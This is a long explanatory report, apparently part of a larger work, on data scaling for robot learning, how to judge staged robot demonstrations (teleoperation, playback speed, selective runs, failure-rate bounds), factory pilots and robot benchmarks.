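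Video can be even cheaper, because the people in it may be doing the work anyway. Understanding AI reports that in May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so it could film its cleaners with cameras on their caps. But much video footage is unusable. Ma and colleagues started with 104,289 hours from public datasets and kept 50,000. They removed clips where the hands were out of view, where the estimated hand position jumped, or where little happened. They kept 98% of one dataset made for the purpose but only 45% of the internet video, partly because they didn't need all of it.

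Video without reliable hand positions can still help. In *Ego4WAM* (2026), pretraining a model only to predict what happens next in 15,000 hours of video improved its later results on a robot benchmark. Ma and colleagues gained much less from video prediction alone, so the benefit seems to depend on the rest of the training. *HumanScale* compared human video with robot recordings at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 hours and concluded that video can be the better source for pretraining, though it judged both by prediction error.

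Simulation works well for walking but less well for handling objects. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 environments, according to Understanding AI. A real robot trained on these data could put an apple on a plate. The researchers left out cloth, food and tight insertions because simulators don't reproduce them well enough. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed doubt that simulation alone will close this gap.

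The table below lists the sizes of some leading datasets. Dyna Robotics (2026) has the largest company dataset listed. The figures for Scale AI, a data supplier, and Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled by 21 institutions, come from Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

| Dataset | Kind of data | Hours | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics | Human video | Over 1,000,000 | Company |
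| HumanNet | Human video, some of it filmed by onlookers | 1,000,000 | Open |
| Generalist AI | Wearables | Over 500,000 | Company |
| Xiaomi | Handheld grippers | Over 100,000 | Company |
| Scale AI | Teleoperated and autonomous robots | Over 100,000 | Company |
| Open-HumanWAM-50K | Human video, filtered | 50,000 | Open |
| ABC-130K | Robots | 3,500 | Open |
| Open X-Embodiment | Robots | About 2,000 | Open |

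University researchers therefore have about as much human video as the companies, but far less robot data. ABC-130K is the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, and Scale AI collected roughly 30 times as much in 2025 alone.

### How long a tenfold increase would take

In November 2025 Generalist AI reported that it was collecting over 10,000 new hours of data a week. Over the next five months its dataset grew from 270,000 hours to more than 500,000, or roughly 10,500 a week, which matches the reported rate. The company also said that collection was accelerating. The growth up to April shows little sign of that, though the company gave the total only as "over half a million", so the actual figure may have been higher. It gave no new total when it announced GEN-1.5 in August.

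A further tenfold increase would take the dataset to 5 million hours. The time needed depends heavily on whether the collection rate rises.

| Collection rate | Time to go from 500,000 to 5 million hours |
|---|---|
| 10,000 hours a week | 8.6 years |
| 20,000 hours a week | 4.3 years |
| 100,000 hours a week | 10 months |
| 10,000 hours a week at first, doubling every year | 2.8 years |

At an exponent of 0.3, ten times as much data halves the error. If a company collected a constant 10,000 hours of data a week, the first halving would take almost nine years and the next about 86 years, because it would require 45 million more hours. Progress will therefore slow drastically for any company that collects data at a constant rate, even if the scaling law holds perfectly.

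Collecting data faster looks feasible. If each person records for 40 hours a week, 250 people can supply 10,000 hours a week and 2,500 people can supply 100,000. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, the larger team would cost $2 million a week. Finding enough variety may be harder. In the single-task studies, repeating a task in the same place soon stopped helping, so the company would have to keep finding new workplaces and new kinds of work.

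For some models, even fast growth in data would hardly change the prediction error. gmagazine reports that the error of Dyna Robotics' DYNA-2 model falls with an exponent of only 0.018 as video increases. A thousandfold increase in video cut the error by 12%, and halving the error would take about 50 quadrillion times as much video. But DYNA-2's success on robots more than doubled over the same thousandfold increase, so its prediction error is a poor guide to how much video the company should buy.

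### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which took slightly less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

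Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Potter says the biggest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a token averages three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to read 20 trillion tokens.

The size of the gap depends on which language model is used for comparison. GPT-3, which could already attempt many tasks from a few examples, trained on about 300 billion tokens. The same arithmetic gives 15 million hours, or 1,700 years. That is close to an estimate by GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, that practical robots will require at least 10 million hours. Global Times, which reports the estimate, doesn't explain how the brokerage reached it.

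The 100,000-year figure also assumes, without a clear reason, that a robot needs an hour of practice for each hour a person would spend reading. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says that robots will probably need more, because acting in the physical world is more complex. But they might need less, because developers can start from a model already trained on images and text. Nobody has measured the ratio, so the figure is better read as an illustration of scale than as a requirement.

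Goldberg's forecast of the time needed is weaker than his estimate of the gap, because many people can record data at once. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. About 440,000 people could record that much in a year if each worked 2,000 hours, and at the illustrative $20 an hour, their labor would cost $17.5 billion. Recording by teleoperation would also require a huge number of robots, but recording with wearables or cameras would not.

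Datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. Generalist AI's half a million hours amount to 57 years, and Dyna Robotics' million hours to 114. If these hours count as robot data, the gap has shrunk from about 100,000-fold to about 900-fold. They probably don't count under Goldberg's definition, because he says robot training needs video paired with the robot's own motion commands. That definition seems too strict, since GEN-1 had no robot data in its pretraining and needed only about an hour of it for each of its 99% results.

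Goldberg also doubts that internet video can fill the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but exact three-dimensional finger movements are hard to recover from flat images, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. But Ma and colleagues found that even imprecise estimates of movement are useful. Internet video made up about four fifths of their dataset, and policies pretrained on more of the dataset did better on robots.

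Roboticists disagree about whether more data would be enough. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as Goldberg's article, presents a debate that six researchers held at a conference in May. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the arguments. Russ Tedrake said that as his team collected more demonstrations, robots slicing apples began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program. Daniela Rus argued that equations can't capture tasks such as folding laundry.

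On the other side, Aude Billard argued that real-world data are scarce while the variations in physical tasks are endless, so scaling without underlying structure could produce brittle robots. Leslie Kaelbling said that systems built without models may work "until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg favoured combining the two approaches. Tedrake's apple slicing supports the claim that data can replace some hand-written rules, but it doesn't show that robots can avoid the rare failures that worry Kaelbling.

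### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg proposes collecting data from robots as they do paid work. A company first builds a robot for one job, using classical engineering wherever learning is not yet reliable. It then uses recordings of that work to improve the robot and teach it related jobs. A better robot attracts more customers, and serving them produces more data.

He gives two examples. Waymo's taxis drive themselves but get help from remote operators in unfamiliar situations. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes machines that sort packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which the company also used to develop a machine that stacks packages.

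Ambi's example shows that the loop can start, but also how slowly it turns with a small fleet. Twenty-two years of data in four years comes to about 48,000 hours a year, less than a tenth of what Generalist AI collects from people. The rate rises in proportion to the number of robots:

| Robots working 80 hours a week | Hours of data a week | Time to collect 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 10,000 | 1,700 years |
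| 10,000 | 800,000 | 21 years |
| 100,000 | 8 million | 2 years |

A fleet of 100,000 robots could therefore close Goldberg's gap in about two years if all its recordings were useful, but most of them probably wouldn't be. Goldberg notes that factories save little of their robots' data, partly because welding the same car door every day adds nothing new. Packages vary more than car doors, but even a million hours of sorting them would provide no data on other tasks, such as cooking.

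Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot has to do useful work before it can collect data on the job, but making it useful probably takes a lot of data. Waymo and Ambi avoided the problem by choosing jobs where the objects or traffic vary but the task stays the same, so classical engineering could handle much of the work. A household robot can't start this way, because a customer would expect it to do many tasks in a home it has never seen.

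Developers are therefore trying to build the first useful robot with other data. Pathak is betting on highly varied simulation, and Generalist AI on data from wearables. If either produces a robot that customers will pay for, the supply of data could grow much faster than it could if a company hired people to collect it. Nobody can predict from today's collection rates when that will happen, so the loop is a major source of uncertainty in any long-range forecast.

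### Whether video leaves out what hands need

Recording more hours of video won't supply information that video doesn't capture. Rodney Brooks, who has founded several robotics companies, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that this is the main problem with training on video. He was responding to plans by Figure and Tesla to train humanoids by filming people at work.

His argument starts from the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers already knew how to capture the signal and keep what mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. We have no such tradition for touch, and no established way to store, transmit or replay it.

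Brooks then shows how much people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a laboratory video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that visual data alone can't teach dexterity, and that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use.

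The woman in the match experiment did light the match, so the experiment doesn't quite show that touch is indispensable. She could still feel forces through her muscles, and she had learned the skill with full sensation, so a robot with neither advantage might do much worse. But a camera on a robot's wrist can give it a close view that a person doesn't have.

Models trained since then have learned more without touch than Brooks's argument would suggest. Ma and colleagues reduced each moment of human video to 16 numbers, which give the position and angle of each wrist and how far each hand is open, but not touch or force. After further training on robot data, their policy succeeded in 67.5% of attempts at four real tasks with the tablecloth and lighting changed. A policy trained without the human video succeeded in 2.5%.

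That is a large gain, and it shows that video helps a robot recognise what to do when a scene looks different, as with a new tablecloth. But Brooks's objection is about touch, and the result is much weaker evidence on whether a robot can feel a screw starting to cross its thread.

Wearables provide a better test because the wearer can feel the object and adjust their grip, so touch shapes the recorded movements even if nobody records the touch itself. GEN-1 learned to put phones into cases this way. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the newer model opens zippers and jars and takes money out of wallets. Over ten such tasks, it succeeded in 83% of attempts after training on five minutes of data per task. These tasks take some dexterity, so Brooks was probably too pessimistic about what a robot can learn without touch data. But the company describes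 the tasks as short and simple, and one failure in six would be too many in a factory.

*What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at what video leaves out. The researchers trained models to predict the next 1.5 seconds of a video from its first frame and the person's recorded movements. They measured how well the predicted outlines of the hands and objects overlapped with the real ones, using 150 clips from people and places not in the training data.

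Increasing the training video from 300 to 30,000 hours improved predictions of both hands and objects, but objects lagged far behind. In one example, the best model placed a person's hands almost exactly right but got the shape of the paper they were folding wrong throughout. Even when the models received a drawing of the person's skeleton, which brought the hands close to their maximum accuracy, accuracy for objects levelled off far below what a useful simulator would need.

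This partly supports Brooks, since a robot needs to know how the paper will respond to its fingers. But missing touch data may not be the cause. When Dong and colleagues focused the training on the moving objects instead of the whole scene, accuracy for objects levelled off at a higher point, so the models had evidently not learned everything they could from the video. A large gap remained, and the study can't show how much of it touch data would close.

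Some researchers do record touch. Davison describes RH20T, a dataset of more than 110,000 robot sequences with force, sound and touch data, covering about 150 tasks such as plugging in cables and cutting vegetables. Its creator, Hao-Shu Fang, now wants to have people wear similar sensors during everyday work, which would combine touch data with the low cost of wearables. Brooks praises an MIT device that links a person's hand to a robot hand with touch sensors.

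Until large amounts of such data exist, robots will probably improve more slowly at jobs that depend on force than at jobs that depend on sight. The RAI Institute says vision-language-action models are still far from reliably doing fast, multi-step tasks that require careful control of force, such as cooking dinner or replacing a light switch.

### Compute for training

According to Epoch AI, the largest robot manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields, so compute doesn't seem to be what holds them back. Some individual figures suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI estimates that Helix, a 2025 model from Figure, took 8.8 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Grok 4, the largest language-model run in Epoch AI's key findings, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or nearly 5,700 times as many. Newer robot models have probably narrowed the gap.

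A robotics company with enough money could therefore increase its compute many times over using existing chips and methods, but it has no comparable way to increase its data. In November 2025, Generalist AI's training system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, or about 60,000 hours. At that speed, it would take four hours to process the 10,000 hours the company collected in a week.

The cost of compute still limits research. Xiaomi ran its scaling experiments on only a fraction of its gripper data, citing its compute budget. Because of the cost, Dong and colleagues trained their largest model in only one of the two ways they were comparing. GEN-1.5 had been pretraining for over eight months when Generalist AI announced it. A company can afford one such run more easily than the dozens of smaller ones it would need to fit a reliable scaling law.

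### Compute on the robot

A robot has to react before a glass slips out of its hand, whereas a language model can take several seconds to answer. This limits the size of the model a robot can use. A model with 5 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 gigabytes. If the robot's computer reads the whole model for each decision and makes ten decisions a second, it has to read 100 gigabytes a second from memory. A model ten times larger would require 1,000 gigabytes a second, and the computer's power is limited because it shares a battery with the motors.

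Developers have found ways to ease this limit, such as the small network that generates movements in Xiaomi's policy. DYNA-2 learns to predict video during training but skips that step on the robot, according to gmagazine. Other models use only part of the network for each decision, or compute the next movement while the robot is still carrying out the last one. A developer can also run the model on a remote server, but a slow connection could leave the robot acting on an image from before the glass began to slip.

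## What staged demonstrations show

Most people form their impression of robots from demonstrations, such as a video of a robot folding shirts or a live event where one serves drinks. In a staged demonstration, the developer chooses the task, the place, the camera angle and, for a video, which attempt to show. If the footage is real and nobody is steering the robot, it proves that the hardware and the policy can do the task at least once. If a person is steering, it proves only that the hardware can.

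To learn more than that, a viewer needs to know five things:

1. Whether a policy or a person controlled the robot.
2. How fast the video is playing.
3. How many attempts the developer made, and how many succeeded.
4. Whether the place and the objects were in the training data.
5. Who stepped in to help the robot, and how often.

### Remote control, disclosed and undisclosed

*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes between pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated robots. Observers can find it hard to tell which they are watching, because the same body makes the same kinds of movement under all three kinds of control.

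The best-known dispute concerns Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and would walk among them, according to PC Gamer. The robots did walk without remote control, but Musk didn't mention that Tesla employees elsewhere were overseeing many of the interactions with guests, which Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported a few days later.

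Musk's remark was true, since a teleoperated robot is not a canned video, but it left out that people were operating the robots remotely. One robot bartender did say that a human was assisting it. Gene Munster, a professional investor, said afterwards that he had been "fooled", though he still thought the event showed what such products could become. Bloomberg's sources said the operators were needed because Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand, which left too little time to prepare the software.

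The event therefore showed that Optimus could walk by itself and that its hands could pour a drink under human control. It did not provide evidence that a policy could tend bar without a human operator.

*Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a Miami event where an Optimus robot handing out water knocked some bottles off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Some people who saw the video guessed that the robot was copying a remote operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. The gesture fits that guess, but the video can't confirm it, and Tesla did not immediately respond to questions.

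Two months earlier, Musk had described an Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". That rules out a person controlling the robot with a headset, but "AI" could mean either a policy that reproduces a recorded kick without interpreting the opponent's movements or one that uses those movements to choose when to kick.

The home-robot company 1X has been more open about remote control. Its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, still needs help, as Merritt noted in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025). If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it, as 1X explains on its order page. The owner has to give the expert access, and rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

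In one of the first press trials of NEO, a person in a headset controlled the robot's every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The trial reveals little about NEO's policy, which wasn't in control, but it suggests that the robot's body or the remote-control system was slow and unsteady even with a person making the decisions.

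DroneXL (2025) concluded at the launch that NEO could not yet fold laundry or load a dishwasher by itself. In 1X's own videos, NEO carries a mug to the kitchen and waters a plant autonomously. Both can be true because the chores differ, but they don't show how much of an ordinary day's housework NEO would do unaided. OODA Loop reported that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous when deliveries began. According to 1X (2026), buyers had already taken the whole first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch.

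### Playback speed and unseen attempts

At ten times normal speed, NEO's two-minute fold would last 12 seconds and look brisk. Generalist AI avoids this confusion by labelling the speed of its GEN-1 videos. Its short clips run at normal speed, and its long runs play 50 times faster, so an hour of work takes 72 seconds to watch. That is a sensible way to show endurance, but viewers can't judge how smoothly the robot worked, because a five-second hesitation lasts only a tenth of a second.

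Reported times also need careful reading. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. Generalist AI starts timing when the robot first touches the box to fold it and stops when the fold is complete. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it leaves out the time spent fetching each box and putting it aside, which a packing business would also pay for.

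Google DeepMind's results show how much the number of attempts matters. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a set of new robot models. One of them can make a five-fingered hand tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The company also published success rates, which Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists:

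| Task with a five-fingered hand | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

A robot described as able to seal a ziplock bag fails three times in five. At that rate, a film crew that recorded five attempts would have a 92% chance of capturing at least one success. The robot succeeds two and a half times as often at unscrewing a bulb as at screwing one in, but videos of the two tasks could look equally convincing. Google DeepMind acknowledges that manipulation with several fingers remains challenging.

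### Familiar places and choreographed routines

GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row after training on that particular task. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* compares this with π0.6, a model from Physical Intelligence that folded varied items in a home it had never seen. The newsletter describes GEN-1's duration and reliability as notable, but the ability to handle novelty as probably more impressive. That seems right for someone who wants a general-purpose robot, but such a robot also needs endurance, and the 86 shirts are better evidence of that.

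Choreographed routines are even further from a test of general ability. In a dance or martial-arts display, the developer fixes the whole sequence of movements in advance. The robot needs strong motors and good balance, and its policy has to correct small errors before they cause a fall. Doing this well is an achievement, but the robot never has to work out what to do next. A robot whose policy only tracks recorded movements would hit a chair left in its path.

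Demonstrations can show how a robot responds when something goes wrong unexpectedly on camera. In one of Generalist AI's videos, GEN-1 sorts car parts into kits. If a washer slips in its grip, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand as well. Generalist AI says these recoveries are well outside the training data. A viewer would find that hard to check because the training data contains half a million hours of recordings.

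A demonstration is more convincing if a visitor chooses the disturbance. The developer could still prepare for common ones, such as moving the washer, but probably not for everything a visitor might try.

### What an unbroken run proves

Long runs without a break are the most informative demonstrations Generalist AI has published, because they put a limit on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot fails each attempt independently with probability p. The chance that it gets through n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

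(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot handles 200 boxes in a row without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. A robot that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the run. The true failure rate may well be lower, but the run alone can't show it.

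The calculation assumes that the developer decided to publish the run before knowing how it would go. If the developer makes k runs and shows an unbroken one, a mediocre robot has k chances to be lucky. The bound is then the value of p that solves

1 − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ = 0.05

For ten runs this gives about 5.3/n, and for a hundred about 7.6/n. The table applies these bounds to four of GEN-1's runs.

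| Unbroken run | Bound if it was the only run | Bound if it was the best of 10 | Bound if it was the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 T-shirts | 3.5% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 phones | 3.0% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| 200 boxes | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,800 blocks | 0.17% | 0.29% | 0.42% |

Generalist AI doesn't say how many runs it made. A developer could also film the robot continuously and publish only the longest stretch without a mistake. A robot that spoils one shirt in 20 would need about 1,600 shirts, on average, to produce 86 good ones in a row, which is 27 hours of filming at a shirt a minute. But luck can't plausibly explain the block-packing result, because a robot that dropped one block in a hundred would need about 7 billion attempts, on average, to pack 1,800 in a row. Packing blocks is easy, but GEN-1 evidently does it very reliably under those conditions.

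The runs would also be unlikely at the 99% success rate that the company reports for three of its tasks. At exactly 99%, the chance of 200 good boxes in a row is 13%, and the chance of completing all three runs (200 boxes, 200 vacuum cleaners and 100 phones) on the first try is below 1%. The true rates may be somewhat above 99%, or the company may have picked its best runs.

Work done "without intervention" could also include failures. A robot could crush a box, push it aside and start the next one with nobody touching anything. In that case, the bounds in the table apply to how often a person has to step in, and the robot may spoil boxes more often than that. Both rates matter to a customer, who pays for spoiled boxes as well as workers' time.

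Even a perfect run covers only the conditions in which it took place. All 200 boxes presumably went through much the same lighting, table height and camera position, so the run tested the robot at only one bench. With n = 1, the exact formula gives a bound of 95%, which means that success at one randomly chosen bench is compatible with failure at up to 95% of benches. Even that bound assumes a random choice, and a developer doesn't choose the bench at random. To show with the same confidence that a robot works at at least 90% of benches, a developer would need it to succeed at 29 different benches with no failures.

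Lin and colleagues' pouring policy succeeded less than half as often in its worst new location as it did on average. A long run filmed at one of the better locations would not have shown this gap.

### The developers' case for demonstrations

Developers can reasonably answer that one success is enough to refute a claim that something can't be done. Many roboticists believed that a highly reliable policy required a huge set of teleoperated recordings. Generalist AI calls GEN-1 an existence proof that pretraining on data from wearable devices can be enough, and a handful of well-documented tasks supports that claim.

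Video also shows what a success rate leaves out. A policy that drops a washer and recovers gets the same score as one that never drops it, but an engineer who watches the recovery learns something about how the first policy might cope in other situations. Teleoperated demonstrations are useful too, because if a skilled operator can't make a robot close a dishwasher without stumbling, better training data alone may not solve the problem.

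1X also uses remote operation to improve the policy. Each session gets a chore done and produces training data from a real home, where objects and their arrangement vary much more than in a factory. This is a version of the loop Goldberg proposed, with a person doing what the policy can't yet do.

Critics mostly object to what audiences are led to infer. On the evening that operators helped Optimus pour drinks, Musk said it would be able to babysit, mow the lawn and fetch groceries. Nothing the robots did that night was evidence for those abilities. Disclosing the operator's role answers part of the objection, because viewers can then at least judge the hardware. But even with full disclosure, a buyer can't tell from a video of one success how often the robot will fail.

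### Factory pilots and working robots

A factory pilot with a reported success rate gives a buyer some of that information. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced results from a trial with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo 2. On working production lines in Hungary and Germany, the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It succeeded 96% of the time (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026).

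GEN-1 has done similar work for more than an hour without intervention, but in a demonstration by its developer. Apollo 2's 96% is more informative about factory use because it comes from two real plants and includes the failures.

The robot had already trained for the task. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly over a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. Apptronik had also used teleoperation to train earlier Apollo robots for specific jobs at Mercedes-Benz, according to CarSifu's *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories*. The pilot shows that a policy trained for a job can do it on a working factory line, but not how the same policy would perform at a workstation it had never trained for.

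Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved, as 凤凰网 pointed out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% came from 50 attempts, the true rate could be from about 87% to 99%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%.

It also matters whether the figure refers to brackets or trays. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time and a tray holds ten, only about two thirds of the trays will be right without correction.

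*Mercedes-Benz Aktie*, an article for investors, argues that 96% is impressive for a robot that perceives its own surroundings but too low for regular production, because a person has to put each failure right or the line stalls. The pace of work determines how serious this is. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot handles one bracket every 30 seconds:

| Success rate | Average time between failures |
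|---|---|
| 96% | 12.5 minutes |
| 99% | 50 minutes |
| 99.9% | 8.3 hours |

At a 96% success rate, one worker might be able to look after several robots if each failure took only a few seconds to fix, but a robot would be useless if every failure stopped the line. So a factory manager also needs to know the number of interventions per hour and how long each one takes.

Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, says developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. If she is right, a rising success rate in one factory job may be weak evidence of progress towards a general-purpose robot, and achieving it could even slow that progress.

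Some simpler robots have long records of paid work. Goldberg's figures for four years of package sorting by Ambi Robotics' machines work out to about 520 packages per machine-hour. If each machine drops three packages an hour and needs a person's help with them, it drops about 0.6% of the packages it handles.

A record like Ambi's is much more useful to a customer than a video, because it covers ordinary days as well as good ones and includes human help. For Apollo 2, a similar record would give the hours worked, the brackets placed and the number of times a worker stepped in. For NEO, it would give the share of chores that owners handed to an expert. But Ambi's machines do only one job, so their record can't show how a robot would perform across the many jobs that developers of humanoids promise.

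## What robot benchmarks show

Benchmark organisers give every policy the same tasks and count failures as well as successes. This avoids the main weakness of demonstrations, and a benchmark can cover dozens of jobs, while a work record like Ambi's covers one. Scores rose fast in 2026, but one model succeeded in three quarters of its attempts on one benchmark and a seventh of its attempts on another, so a score means little without a description of the tasks.

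### Why robots are hard to benchmark

Researchers can give every language model the same question, but a robot's result also depends on its arm, its cameras, the lighting and where each object sits on the table. Understanding Robots describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that walked well on almost every surface but tripped on one high-friction carpet. The company's engineers then bought more carpets to test it on.

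Physical trials are also slow. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots. Testing one policy 180 times on the real tasks took 202 minutes, or 67 seconds per attempt, including resetting the scene. To reset a scene, an evaluator lays a transparent picture of the correct layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. This works for bowls, but an evaluator can't exactly reproduce the wrinkles in a towel.

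A simulator can restore a scene almost perfectly, and RoboDojo's simulator can run 80 scenes at once on eight graphics processors. But a policy that succeeds in simulation may still fail on a real robot.

### How a simulated benchmark works

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark of 365 kitchen tasks. Its 2,500 kitchens pair each of 50 floor plans, copied from American homes on a property website, with 50 sets of appliances and finishes. Of the tasks, 65 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and 300 combine several.

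In the standard test, developers train a policy on 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 tasks, then test it on 50 tasks. Of these, 18 need one skill, 16 are multi-step tasks from the training data, and 16 are multi-step tasks that are not in the training data. The main score is the average success rate over all 50.

Researchers can also use the benchmark to measure the effect of extra data, because they can hold everything else fixed. Nasiriany and colleagues did this with GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. Raising the number of demonstrations per test task from 50 to 500 increased the model's success rate from 21% to 44% without pretraining on the benchmark's data, and from 36% to 51% with it.

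The kind of pretraining data mattered too. With 50 demonstrations per test task, pretraining on 300 tasks instead of 50 raised success from 35% to 40%. Adding 1,615 hours of computer-generated demonstrations then lowered it to 36%. Nasiriany and colleagues found that the generated demonstrations varied in quality. A forecast based only on hours of data would have predicted a rise.

### Blind comparisons on real robots

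In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks instead of reproducing a standard setup. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and hid their names. The evaluator arranged objects, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from the same starting layout, then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and recorded which one did better.

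A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Here θ_A and θ_B are the abilities of the two policies. If the abilities are equal, each policy has a 50% chance of winning, and if they differ by 1, the better policy has a 73% chance. Software finds the abilities that best fit the recorded preferences. The plain formula doesn't account for the difficulty of the task, but a task that both policies fail provides little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for how hard a task is and how well each policy suits it.

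To check RoboArena's ranking, which is based on comparing pairs of policies, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts across 612 comparisons. The pairwise ranking matched the ranking from all these attempts more closely than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the pairwise and full rankings come from the same scenes and evaluators.

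A rating measures a robot policy's performance only relative to other policies. In June 2026, Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese startup Spirit AI, led RoboArena with 1,924 points, ahead of an NVIDIA policy with 1,881, according to eWeek's *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking*. If these points work like chess ratings, Spirit v1.6 would win about 56% of its comparisons with the runner-up, but both policies might still fail most of their tasks.

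*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates as well as rankings. Its evaluators ran 5,699 blind comparisons in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories. The success rate was 31% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

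The team also trained five policies on 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks. After this training, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts on a single research arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. But on the Unitree G1 humanoid, the five policies failed all 625 attempts at tasks such as carrying a box, folding a towel and hanging up keys. The best policy met an average of 23% of a task's criteria.

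Training on the tasks also changed how the policies ranked. On the research arm, π0.5 came last of the five without task-specific training and first with it. A ranking made without such training is therefore a poor basis for choosing a policy if the buyer plans to train the robot for particular jobs.

### How many trials it takes to tell two policies apart

Suppose two policies have true success rates p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many attempts with each:

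n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies the formula, with robot time calculated at RoboDojo's 67 seconds per attempt.

| True success rates | Attempts per policy | Robot time for both |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 20 | 45 minutes |
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 3.4 hours |
| 50% and 60% | 380 | 14 hours |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 58 hours |
| 95% and 99% | 280 | 10 hours |

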